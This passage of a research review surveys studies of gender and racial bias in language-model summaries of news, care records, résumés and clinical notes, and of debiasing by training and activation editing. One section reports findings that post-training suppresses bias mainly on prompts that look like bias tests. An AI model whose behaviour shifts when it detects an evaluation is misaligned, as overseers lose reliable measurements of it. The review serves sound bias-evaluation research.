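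This version of BART also had the highest representation score, 0.24, which means the classifier guessed correctly 62% of the time. Steen and Markert read the summaries that differed most and found that BART sometimes pointed out a woman's gender when she was appointed to a powerful position. It wrote "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, compared with "first man" once and "first male" never. One summary called Melissa Levin, an invented person, the first female executive of her company, which the article didn't support. Steen and Markert found no similar pattern in the other models. GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same relevance ratings to the summaries about women and those about men.

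The results for race were similar. With names typical of Black and White Americans, six of the seven models had inclusion scores of 0.04 or less. The BBC version of BART scored 0.17 and was more likely to mention people with typically Black names.

Older models also add unsupported nationalities to summaries. *AdvSumm* (2025) examined how often BART does this when a person's name suggests a different country. Extra training to reduce the bias lowered the rate for Asian countries, but the rate rose slightly for a few pairs, such as Britain and Japan.

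### Have newer models stopped doing this?

Inclusion bias is still low in models from 2025, but there is too little evidence on invented names to show whether anything has changed. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) ran Steen and Markert's test on eight models, using one male and one female version of each of the 683 articles and asking for one-sentence summaries. They also gave the models questions from BBQ, the multiple-choice test for stereotyped answers.

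| | Inclusion score | Hallucination score | Size of average BBQ bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.259 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.010 | 0.450 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.020 | 0.289 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.026 | 0.379 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.421 | 16.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.048 | 0.500 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.056 | 0.375 | 9.5 |
| o4-mini | 0.088 | 0.314 | 11.3 |

Even o4-mini's inclusion score of 0.088 corresponds to a gap of at most about two percentage points, and without confidence intervals it is unclear whether that gap is due to chance.

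Claude's hallucination score is the highest possible, but this shows only that all the invented names the test could classify belonged to one gender. Mekky and colleagues take it as a sign that Claude struggles with hallucination, but they don't report how many such names there were. A one-sentence summary has little room for extra people, so there may have been only a handful. If a model invented four people and chose each one's gender by coin toss, all four would have the same gender one time in eight.

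The table also allows a small test of whether models keep the same ranking across tasks. The rank correlation is about −0.43 between BBQ and the inclusion score, and about −0.29 between BBQ and the hallucination score. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant, so both results are weak evidence, but there is no sign that BBQ predicts bias in summaries. Claude ranked first on BBQ but sixth of eight on inclusion. Mekky and colleagues ran tests in nine areas, including medicine, law and recruitment, and similarly concluded that bias doesn't transfer predictably between them.

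A model can also add a gender to a person whose gender the source text doesn't specify. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) wrote the 640 short texts in *ProText* to test for this in summaries and rewrites, but so far they have reported results only for rewrites, by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When a text used "he" or "she" for the main character, the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender that followed stereotypes. In one rewrite, a social worker of unspecified gender became "the nice lady". For neutral nouns such as "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she".

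These were requests for humorous or journalistic rewrites, which leave more room for invention than summaries do. The pattern is still consistent with Steen and Markert's results, because the models mostly preserved what the source stated and relied on stereotypes when it left something open. Nobody appears to have run either test on the frontier models of 2026.

### The same requests, decided and summarised

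Huijzer and Chen ran the closest direct test of whether a disparity carries over to summaries. They had models decide the same 70 requests both from the original text and from a summary with the identity words masked. If a 25-year-old Turkish woman wanted a loan, for example, the decision based on the summary would have to rely on whichever arguments for and against the loan the summary kept.

Huijzer and Chen varied the applicant's gender, age (25, 45 or 65) and background (European-American, African-American, Mexican, Dutch, Turkish or Moroccan). They either stated gender and background in the prompt or implied them with a name, and ran everything in English and Dutch on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which makes eight combinations of model, language and cue.

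In decisions, both models tended to favour women, younger people and African-Americans. They favoured other minority backgrounds less consistently. GPT-3.5 was significantly less likely to approve requests from Turkish applicants than from European-Americans when the prompt stated the applicant's background. The gaps were smaller in summaries, based on the published estimates averaged over the eight combinations.

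| Average change in the log odds of "Yes" | Decision from the original text | Decision from the masked summary |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +0.109 | +0.006 |
| African-American compared with European-American | +0.199 | +0.020 |
| Age 25 compared with 65 | +0.173 | +0.030 |
| Age 45 compared with 65 | +0.109 | +0.031 |

An increase of 0.2 in the log odds would raise a 50% chance of approval to about 55%, and an increase of 0.02 would raise it to 50.5%. All four averages have the same direction in summaries as in decisions, but they are about 6% to 28% as large.

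Only one of the 64 estimates for summaries was significant, an age effect in GPT-3.5's English summaries. This is weak evidence of bias, because about three of 64 would be significant by chance. Huijzer and Chen also describe the effect inconsistently. In their results section, they place it among prompts that used names, but in their conclusion, they place it among prompts that stated identity outright. They also say in the results section that it concerns 25-year-olds, although the largest estimate in the table is for 45-year-olds.

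Huijzer and Chen also tested whether extra instructions could reduce the bias in decisions. The most effective one described the model as an expert in unbiased decisions, stated rules about equal treatment and set out steps for reaching a decision from the relevant facts alone. This reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average. Instructions generally helped more when the prompt stated the applicant's identity than when it only implied it. Every instruction reduced GPT-4o's bias, while results for GPT-3.5 were mixed. For summaries, they also tried instructing the models to copy phrases directly from the source, but there was too little bias to judge whether this helped.

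### Could short texts and masking hide a disparity?

Short texts could hide some kinds of disparity. The requests averaged only 120 words, so a summary could keep nearly every argument, and a model that tends to drop points in favour of one group would have little chance to do so. It would have more chance when summarising a home-care client's 2,000-word file, because it would have to leave more out.

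Masking also removes some of the evidence. If a summary describes one applicant as "a young Moroccan" and another as "the applicant", the script deletes the difference. It would probably also delete "woman" from BART's "first woman", the clearest stereotype that Steen and Markert found. Whether a summary mentions identity can matter in its own right. A doctor, for example, needs to know whether a drug trial involved children or pensioners. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) therefore measures how well summaries of biomedical studies retain the age group studied, and how often they omit it or invent one.

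In practice, people who read summaries usually see the identity words. GPT-4o favoured some groups when it read the original request, and it might do the same when it reads an unmasked summary. Huijzer and Chen's result suggests that summarising adds little bias to the facts, but not that summarising a case first makes the decision fairer.

The second decision may also be a poor measure of what changed. GPT-4o's estimated probability of approving a typical request from a 65-year-old European-American man was about 88% when it read the original English texts with identity stated, but about 49% when it read the masked summary. Summarising and masking evidently changed the answer far more than identity did, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the masked summaries were confusing, for example, the model's answers might have depended less on the arguments the summaries kept.

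However, Huijzer and Chen also compared the summaries' length, sentiment and similarity to the original, and found negligible differences between groups. A large disparity would probably have affected at least one of these. They could test the method's sensitivity as Steen and Markert did, by telling a model to favour women in its summaries and checking whether the masked decisions change. They could also pad the 70 requests to several pages while asking for a summary of the same length.

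### Summaries of long life stories

Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, used much longer texts. In interviews averaging about 3,500 words, 154 Americans described the chapters of their lives. Because the interviews are private, the researchers could use only models they could run themselves, and they chose three small ones: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model summarised every interview five times and listed the person's core values.

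The summaries reused people's own words to a similar extent for all groups, but they made White men's stories more positive. Summaries of their stories also showed the greatest relative increase in language associated with competence. For Black men, all three models increased language associated with warmth. Subbiah and colleagues point out that this matches a familiar stereotype of Black people as warm but less competent.

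The four groups told different stories, so these comparisons aren't counterfactual. A model might change one group's stories more because they contain more painful events, or because the speakers use a dialect the model understands less well. Subbiah and colleagues partly addressed this by summarising each interview again with an added sentence stating the person's race and gender, which kept the story the same in both versions.

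Adding that sentence changed some of the values the models listed. Llama 3.1 8B listed hard work more often for White men and less often for White women. For Black men, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth. The 20 values, four groups and three models gave 240 possible changes, of which about 12 would be significant by chance at the 5% level. The result for Black men is more convincing than the others because it appeared in all three models. But the researchers always told the models the person's real identity. Describing the same man as Black in one prompt and White in another would show more directly whether race caused the change.

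Three psychology students also read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries. They reported racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black people's stories, and more gender stereotypes for men than for women. One Black interviewee had described growing up with few positive experiences of White people, and a summary turned this into a "hatred for white people". The students also noticed that models left out or glossed over traumatic events. One woman spoke at length about being molested as a child, and the summary didn't mention it.

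Eight interviews are too few to estimate how often such errors affect each group, and Subbiah and colleagues say many of the differences they measured were small. Their study differs from Huijzer and Chen's in models, groups and measures as well as text length, so it isn't clear that longer texts caused the difference in results. The examples still show that a summary can misrepresent someone in ways that counting names would miss, which is a particular concern when the text is a care record or a résumé.

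## Do summaries of care records and résumés differ by gender or race?

Summaries can differ by gender or race, depending on the model. In a test on real care records, summaries by Google's Gemma played down women's health problems compared with men's, while those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no measurable difference. In summaries of résumés, most of the models tested showed some differences by race but hardly any by gender. Like the tests on news articles and interviews, these tests varied the identity of the person described, not the person requesting the summary.

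### Care records with the gender swapped

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used records from a London local authority, written between 2010 and 2020. In each, a social worker briefly described an older person's needs. Rickman kept records of 200 to 500 words and excluded any that wouldn't make sense with the gender changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy.

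Llama 3 corrected the spelling in each portrait and then rewrote it with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women. Four models (Llama 3, Gemma, and T5 and BART from 2019) summarised both versions of each portrait under six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

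The first comparison was of sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text sounds. Rickman used two automatic tools. SiEBERT labels each sentence positive or negative, and the Regard classifier, which Sheng and colleagues built for their 2019 study, gives a score from 0 to 1. A third tool scored the male and female versions of the original records differently, although only the gender had changed, so Rickman excluded it. The statistical model was, in simplified form:

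score = record + model + length limit + gender + (model × gender) + noise

Here "record" is a baseline for each record, and model × gender is an interaction, which tests whether the gender gap differs between models.

The second comparison counted words on four themes: physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective judgements such as "dirty" or "rude". The third looked at individual words, using a regression suited to counts:

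log(expected count) = baseline + b × man + length limit + record

For the word "complex" in Gemma's summaries, b was 0.46, so the word appeared about 1.6 times (e^0.46) as often for men as for women. Rickman tested thousands of words and called a difference significant only if it passed both this regression and a separate test that corrected for the number of words tested.

| | SiEBERT score, women minus men | Regard score, women minus men | Physical-health terms, men compared with women | Mental-health terms, men compared with women | Words that differed significantly |
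|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | −0.006 | −0.002 | −0.6% | −0.6% | 0 |
| Gemma | +0.042 | +0.007 | +4.7% | +8.1% | 34 |
| T5 | −0.010 | −0.005 | +1.3% | −3.3% | 2 |
| BART | +0.009 | −0.004 | 0.0% | +6.0% | 21 |

Gemma's summaries of care records were more positive about women, which isn't an advantage. A summary that leaves out a fall and a chest infection sounds more positive, but it can make the person seem to need less care.

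The SiEBERT gap means that the tool rated about four more sentences in every hundred as positive when the record was about a woman. The two tools' scores were barely correlated (0.09), yet Gemma showed this gap on both. Gemma's gender gap differs from Llama 3's by more than three standard errors on Regard and more than seven on SiEBERT, so the contrast between the models is more than one result being significant and the other not.

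The average differences in content are modest. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, with 15,065 physical-health terms for men and 14,391 for women, or one extra term for men in every five or six summaries. The test on these totals treats every word as independent, although each record was summarised six times, so its p-values are probably too small. A second run on about 400 artificial case notes supports these results, as Gemma again mentioned physical and mental health significantly more for men and Llama 3 again showed no significant differences.

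### How Gemma described men and women

The individual words show what happened more clearly than the totals do.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |
| Able | 689 | 848 |
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |

Gemma more often began a woman's summary by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", where a man's would begin "Mr Smith has care needs". This difference matters because a summary that describes the document can list its topics without giving the details. In one pair, the man's summary stated that he had gone to hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's summary referred to her "healthcare journey" and "subsequent health complications".

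Another pair described an 84-year-old living alone. Gemma's summary for the man said he had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Its summary of the woman's otherwise identical record included the sentence "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

Rickman concludes that Gemma was more direct about men's disabilities and more euphemistic about women's. The word counts mostly fit this conclusion, but "able" was also more common for men, so Gemma seems to have been more direct about both what men could do and what they couldn't.

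The gap came from information that the summaries left out. Rickman checked all the summaries for invented information, using 54 medical terms that didn't appear in the source record, and found only 18 cases, 11 in summaries about women and seven in summaries about men. In the news summaries, by contrast, the clearest gender difference was in the names that models made up. Omission also seems to be more common than invention in practice. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts and reported missing information more often than invented information.

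The older models' summaries sometimes differed more starkly within a single pair. T5 wrote "He is fine" about a man, but described the woman as dishevelled and her clothes as dirty. BART added a sentence about her "unwise decisions" to one woman's summary. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Rickman rightly argues that even one such sentence could influence a care professional, but a single pair can't show that gender was the reason for the difference.

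### Would women get less care?

Nobody has shown that differences between the summaries would change care decisions. Rickman didn't give the summaries to social workers or measure care decisions. The argument for an effect is that councils allocate care by need, and a manager who reads that a man has a complex medical history may act faster than one who reads that a woman is managing despite her limitations. An in-person assessment should correct some of this, though Rickman doubts it would correct all of it. A direct test would be to give social workers one summary from each pair, without telling them about the other, and ask how many hours of care the person needs.

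Rickman's Gemma result also comes from an outdated model, the 7-billion-parameter version from 2024. Google has since released newer versions, including the Gemma 4 model that Eren and colleagues used for their Python experiment, but no one appears to have published a retest of them on care records. A council choosing a model today therefore can't be sure whether Gemma still has this problem.

Llama 3's result may slightly understate how differently it treats women and men. Llama 3 also prepared the texts, and pairs in which it had changed more than the gender were discarded. The remaining records may be ones that it tends to treat alike. Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia. But on these records its counts for women and men were so close that any average difference in the themes must be small. A user could have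 avoided Gemma's gap by choosing another model of similar size and age.

### Résumés with different names

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two hiring steps that companies automate: ranking résumés against a job posting and summarising those that rank highly. They used 525 artificial résumés and 1,175 from a public collection. None had a name, so the researchers added first names typical of Black women, White women, Black men or White men, always with the surname Williams.

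In a second version of the artificial résumés, a language model also added awards, clubs and volunteering to match the candidate's race and gender. For example, Latoya Williams mentored for Black Girls Code, and Heather Williams mentored for Girls Who Code.

Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, summarised the résumés and commented on the candidate's suitability for a role. The researchers scored every summary for reading ease, reading time, positive or negative wording, subjectivity and regard. They then compared the average scores for two versions of the same résumés, such as those with Black women's names and those with White women's names. If the averages differed significantly after correction for multiple tests, they counted an invariance violation:

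violation rate = significant tests ÷ all tests

The design gives each model 80 tests for race, one for each combination of five measures, two pairs of groups, two temperatures, two summary lengths and two points of view (first or third person). There are another 80 tests for gender.

Violations for gender were at or near zero in all six models. Every model except Command-R had some violations for race, and Mixtral 8x7B had the most, averaging 16.76%, or about 13 tests in 80.

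The 17% for Mixtral is the share of tests that found a difference, not the share of Black candidates who got a worse summary. Each test averages over all the résumés and counts a difference in either direction. The paper confuses the two when it suggests that, in the worst case, 20% of the candidates who pass the ranking stage would be portrayed less favourably. The rate also doesn't measure how large the differences are. With 525 pairs of summaries, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference as small as about 0.12 standard deviations, before the correction for multiple tests.

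Some of the racial differences may have causes other than bias. The 20% figure comes from the résumés with added clubs and volunteering, which should make even faithful summaries differ. The length of the names could also affect the scores, because reading ease depends on the number of syllables and reading time on the number of characters. Names such as Lakeisha and Shaniqua are longer than Beth and Amy, so a summary that repeats the name could score differently even if the rest of the text were identical.

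Seshadri and colleagues checked whether their measures detect differences that recruiters care about. They asked six human resources professionals to choose between summaries that differed in one respect, such as whether they gave figures for a candidate's achievements. Most had a preference, and all five measures detected the differences. This supports the measures in general, but the professionals didn't judge whether the summaries for Black and White candidates differed in a way that mattered.

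### Ranking the same résumés

The ranking test used the same résumés and names, so it comes close to comparing two tasks. Four embedding models turned each résumé and job posting into a list of numbers and ranked the résumés by their similarity to the posting. The main measure was how many résumés lost their place near the top after a change of name:

exclusion rate = top-ranked résumés that drop out after the change ÷ all top-ranked résumés

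On average, 45.75% of the résumés in the top five dropped out. Averaged over top fives, top tens and top hundreds, the rate for the artificial résumés was about 32% for changes of either gender or race. So the large difference between race and gender in the summaries didn't appear in the rankings.

Most of this exclusion seems to come from rankings that change with almost any edit. Swapping one White woman's name for another White woman's name changed the rankings about as much as swapping names across race or gender. One model, mistral-embed, dropped 72.76% of the top five when the researchers only replaced line breaks with spaces. Without these controls, all of the exclusion would have been attributed to race and gender.

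Which gender fared better depended on the model. Mistral-embed dropped 63% of the top five résumés when a man's name became a woman's, but only 28% when a woman's name became a man's. The other three models were more likely to drop a résumé when a woman's name became a man's. White men were most often the largest group in mistral-embed's top results, while White women were in those of Cohere's model. A company could therefore reverse the disparity by changing supplier.

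These results do not show that bias is larger in ranking than in summarising, because the two tasks used different kinds of model and the measures respond differently to noise. The exclusion rate rises whenever candidates change places, even if gains and losses are equal for every group. A test of averages does not detect such changes because they cancel out. Gender could therefore have an exclusion rate of 32% in ranking and almost no violations in summarising, even if the systems treated women the same way in both.

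A fairer comparison would use the same measure for ranking and summarisation. Researchers could have a recruiter, or a model acting as one, rank the candidates from their summaries and then calculate the exclusion rate. They would also need to summarise each résumé under two names from the same group, because Seshadri and colleagues ran that control only for ranking.

### Notes written by AI scribes

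An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. Studies from 2026 show that these notes often contain mistakes, but there is less evidence on whether the mistakes depend on the patient's gender or race. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Many failures concerned allergies and medication, and some notes gave the patient an invented identity. Because 31.3% is an overall rate, it doesn't show whether failures were more common for patients of a particular gender or race.

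*Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians signed. At least one of 251 potentially stigmatising terms appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians added such a term to 8.2% of sections and removed one from 5.0%.

These figures probably overstate the stigma. "Control" made up about a third of the matches in the AI drafts, and the word can be harmless, for example when it refers to blood pressure. The researchers also didn't compare patients by race or gender. Still, the result shows that human editing doesn't necessarily make a note more neutral. *Beyond Time Saved* points out that clinicians already describe patients from minority backgrounds in stigmatising terms more often, so the relevant question is whether scribes increase or reduce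 that disparity. Rickman's study can't answer that question for care records, because it didn't include human-written summaries.

Scribes can also introduce a disparity before they summarise, by transcribing some patients' speech less accurately. In *Accents Still Confuse AI*, two speech recognition systems made significantly more errors on clinical texts read by non-native English speakers. Having GPT-4o correct the transcripts recovered the lost accuracy.

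The evidence on whether this affects finished notes is mixed. In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of simulated consultations the same, changed only the accent, and found no significant difference in one scribe's total errors. But the test covered only 70 consultations, according to *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, a news report on the study. That is about five for each combination of voice and role, so the test would probably have detected only a large difference.

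Language seems to matter more when a consultation involves two languages. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found no differences by patients' age, background or education, but lower-quality summaries for patients who switched languages during the visit. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* simulated visits in English and Spanish, and more than half of the interpreter's scripted mistakes ended up in the notes. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words reached the notes more often than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's.

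Human note-takers may handle difficult speech better than AI scribes. HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports that 18 people wrote better notes than 11 AI scribes on five standardised cases. According to TechTarget, the AI tools were less consistent in cases with background noise, face masks or non-native speakers. With only five cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the speaker's English from that of the noise.

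Swapping the patient's gender in a written transcript would miss all these problems, because the test would start after speech recognition. An audit of a scribe needs to vary the voice as well as the words.

### Why did news summaries show so little?

Rickman's care records were longer than Huijzer and Chen's requests, and the most obvious explanation is that they gave the model more to select from. But at 200 to 500 words they were still short, and Rickman sees no compelling reason why length alone would make the language more gendered. Summary length didn't clearly matter either. Allowing the gender gap in sentiment to vary with the length limit did not significantly improve the statistical model. This is weak evidence, because the test combined all four language models and only Gemma had a substantial gap. A limit may also just cut a summary off without making the model more selective.

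Gemma's results don't support another possible explanation, that care records contain more evaluative language than news articles and so give a model more to soften or exaggerate. Gemma used almost the same number of subjective terms for women (22,143) as for men (22,153). The résumé prompts also invited evaluation, by asking about suitability for the job, but they led to almost no gender violations.

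The choice of model explains more. If Rickman had tested only Llama 3, the results would have been near null, like those of Steen and Markert and of Huijzer and Chen. Huijzer and Chen tested only two GPT models, so we don't know how Gemma would have responded to their requests.

The measures also differ. Steen and Markert's inclusion score depends on whether a summary mentions a person. A care record is about one person, so almost any summary will mention them. Gemma could therefore have a perfect inclusion score and still leave out a woman's chest infection. Both studies tested BART, which mentioned women and men about equally often in summaries of news articles but used 21 words at significantly different rates for women and men in summaries of care records. To find out whether the type of document matters, researchers would have to apply word counts like Rickman's to the same models' summaries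 of both news articles and care records.

Disparities look larger in other medical tasks than in summarisation. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 invent 36,000 patient cases covering 18 conditions. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was higher than in American health statistics by 44 percentage points in o3-mini's cases and 31 points in DeepSeek-R1's. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier audits of emergency triage, where a model decides how urgently a patient needs care, and reports that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers from five commercial models. The triage figures can't be compared with the gaps in summaries without a noise floor, which is how often answers change when the patient's gender stays the same.

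## Why would a disparity shrink, survive or reverse when the task changes?

Disparities probably differ between tasks partly because post-training suppresses bias mainly when a model detects that a prompt is about race or gender. Experiments directly support this explanation, as well as the simpler one that some measures are too coarse to show a disparity. Three other explanations fit some of the published results, but no experiment has confirmed them. Attempts to remove bias from inside models suggest that no single internal cause produces the disparities in every task.

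### Five explanations and how they could fail

| Explanation | Prediction that could fail |
|---|---|
| The task leaves the model less freedom | Tightening the constraints within one task, for example by fixing a story's plot, shrinks the disparity |
| Training can check the answer, so it rewards correct answers whoever asks | Training on checkable tasks closes gaps in correctness but not in style |
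| Post-training suppresses bias mainly where a prompt looks like a bias test | Post-training reduces bias much more in prompts that look like bias tests than in other prompts |
| The cue carries information that the model treats as relevant, such as experience | Stating that information for everyone removes the disparity |
| The outcome measure is too coarse | A finer measure finds a disparity in the same outputs |

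If models stereotype less when a task gives them less freedom, that would explain why ChatGPT's stories contained more stereotypes than its other responses. But in English, the models that Feng and colleagues tested stereotyped more when filling in a single word than when writing a story. Rickman came close to testing this idea by varying the length limit on summaries of care records, and the limit had no clear effect on the gender gap.

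A programmer's gender barely affects whether code works, even though a description of the programmer can change the greeting and the style. This could be because code can be checked during training. The effect of dialect is harder to explain this way, because most models solve fewer problems when the request is in African American Vernacular English, even though the programs are just as easy to check. The explanation would need an extra assumption, such as that training includes few requests in the dialect.

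Relevant information clearly matters in some cases, such as when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote different code for junior and senior programmers. When a name changes an answer, it is less clear that this happens because the model infers something relevant from the name.

Coarse measures hide some differences. BART's summaries of care records used physical-health terms equally often for women and men but still differed in individual words. In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) varied the patient's gender and ethnicity in difficult cases from a medical journal, and had models choose one of four answers and explain it. When they added an instruction against bias, GPT-3.5's accuracy on Arab patients didn't change, but its explanations shifted towards feminine language by 0.51 on the researchers' scale. For patients with no stated ethnicity,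 the shift was 0.01 in the other direction. No clinicians reviewed the explanations, so it is unclear whether the difference would matter to a patient.

### Does post-training work only where it recognises race?

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. They used explicit prompts to ask the model how far it agreed that "black" is related to, say, a revolver and "white" to a wallet, and implicit prompts to have it match the words itself. An unbiased model would score about 0% on the explicit prompts and 50% on the implicit ones.

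| Answers linking "black" with something negative | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training reduced bias on prompts that looked like bias tests and increased it on others. The researchers think the post-trained model interpreted "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts as colours, so those prompts didn't trigger its safety training. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the implicit score fell to 38.5%.

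They then tested this explanation by making a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, more likely to represent "black" and "white" as races. Copying the model's internal activity for the phrase "Race: black and white" into the implicit prompts reduced the bias score on those prompts from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model's early layers on examples that treat the two words as racial reduced it to 42.3%. The same training cut bias on explicit prompts from 61.1% to 11.5% and on BBQ questions from 46.5% to 26.4%.

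These experiments are good evidence that recognising race triggers suppression, but weaker evidence that ordinary prompts reveal a hidden racial bias. If the model is treating "black" as a colour, linking it with guilt isn't obviously a judgement about people, although a reader could take it that way. The training examples also discussed discrimination, so they may have taught the model more than what the words mean.

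Other evidence for this explanation is mixed. Models refuse many explicit questions about groups, as it predicts. But reinforcement learning also reduced stereotypes in ChatGPT's stories and debugging help, tasks that don't look like bias tests.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models that show little bias in a simple hiring test can be biased in a more realistic one. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in how often they recommended an interview. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The models favoured Black candidates over White ones, and women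 over men.

The models may have learned to be even-handed only in the simple format. But the realistic prompts also warned against discrimination, so the change is hard to explain as a failure to recognise the subject.

### Does removing bias in one task remove it in others?

If one internal cause produced every disparity, removing it should reduce the disparity in every task. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested a version of this idea on seven older models, such as BERT, that predict missing words. They applied three debiasing methods to each model, including further training on text with the genders swapped. All three methods reduced bias in the models' word predictions.

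The researchers then trained the models for particular tasks. Debiasing generally reduced bias when models judged whether two sentences had similar meanings, but increased it when they predicted occupations from biographies or judged whether one sentence followed from another. After this training, rank correlations between bias on the word-prediction tests and bias on the tasks ranged from −0.17 to 0.38 across the 28 original and debiased models, and only one of the nine correlations was significant.

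One reason is that the models relearned bias from each task's training data, which had between 1.6 and 2.5 masculine words for every feminine one. This can't explain differences between a chatbot's stories, code and summaries, because the same trained model produces all three.

Reducing one disparity can also worsen another. Benkirane and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini further on medical cases balanced by gender and ethnicity. Its accuracy gap between female and male patients fell from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.0. On a bias measure where 0 is ideal, its score for gender improved from −0.25 to −0.02, but its score for ethnicity went from −0.49 to 0.60, which is further from 0 and in the opposite direction.

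| Accuracy compared with patients of no stated ethnicity | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | −1.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

The training reversed an existing ethnic disparity and made it somewhat larger, although some of these differences could be noise. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) found a more encouraging result in Llama 3.1 8B, where training against gender bias also reduced bias on other dimensions. That training taught the model strategies for avoiding bias, which may transfer better than balanced examples.

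### Editing what a model represents

Newer experiments edit a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for prompts about Black and White people and used the difference to define a "race direction", u. They then changed each activation v as follows:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the activation points in the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 4 and 2, the edit would set every activation's value in that direction to 3 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. They made the same edit for gender.

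The researchers found these directions using short artificial scenarios, then applied the edit to decisions about real résumés. Gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, even when a college affiliation rather than a name suggested the candidate's race. So the same directions influence hiring decisions across quite different prompts. The researchers didn't test whether these directions also influence stories or summaries.

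Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, located a set of directions in Gemma 2B's internal representations that encoded race when the model decided on university admissions. They then averaged out the racial differences in those directions while the model made hiring decisions. The hiring bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, fell from 7.28 to 2.67.

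Much of the improvement may have nothing to do with race, because removing random directions also reduced the score to 3.95. This weakens the apparent evidence for a shared cause. When the researchers merely reformatted the admissions prompt as a bulleted list, the edit made Gemma reject about 95% or more of applicants in every racial group. The method also failed to transfer in Llama 3.2 3B.

Gender disparities may carry over between tasks more easily than racial ones. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) took OLMo 7B's activations for "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer, amplified them and inserted them into sentences such as "The nurse was fired because". This changed the gender in 25 of the 26 sentences that the model had originally completed with female pronouns. The model therefore uses some of the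 same internal information about gender in medical text and in sentences about work. Its information about race was less compact, and race was harder to change.

Removing a representation that tasks share won't necessarily remove every disparity. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tested this on two tasks involving the same medical conditions. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into thousands of features that are easier to interpret. In two Gemma 2 models, they found a feature that responded to mentions of Black people and also to words about cocaine and prison.

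In the first task, the models invented patients with a given condition, and the researchers switched this feature off. In the second, the models read notes about real patients and judged whether each was at risk of the condition. The notes came in Black and White versions, and this time the researchers switched off all the race-related features they had identified, seven in one model and nine in the other.

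| Condition | Invented patients who were Black, before and after the edit | Racial gap in judgements of real notes (log odds of "Yes"), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88%, 46% | 0.15, no clear change |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85%, 52% | 0.18, about 0.15 |
| Uterine fibroids | 99%, 73% | 0.51, about 0.46 |

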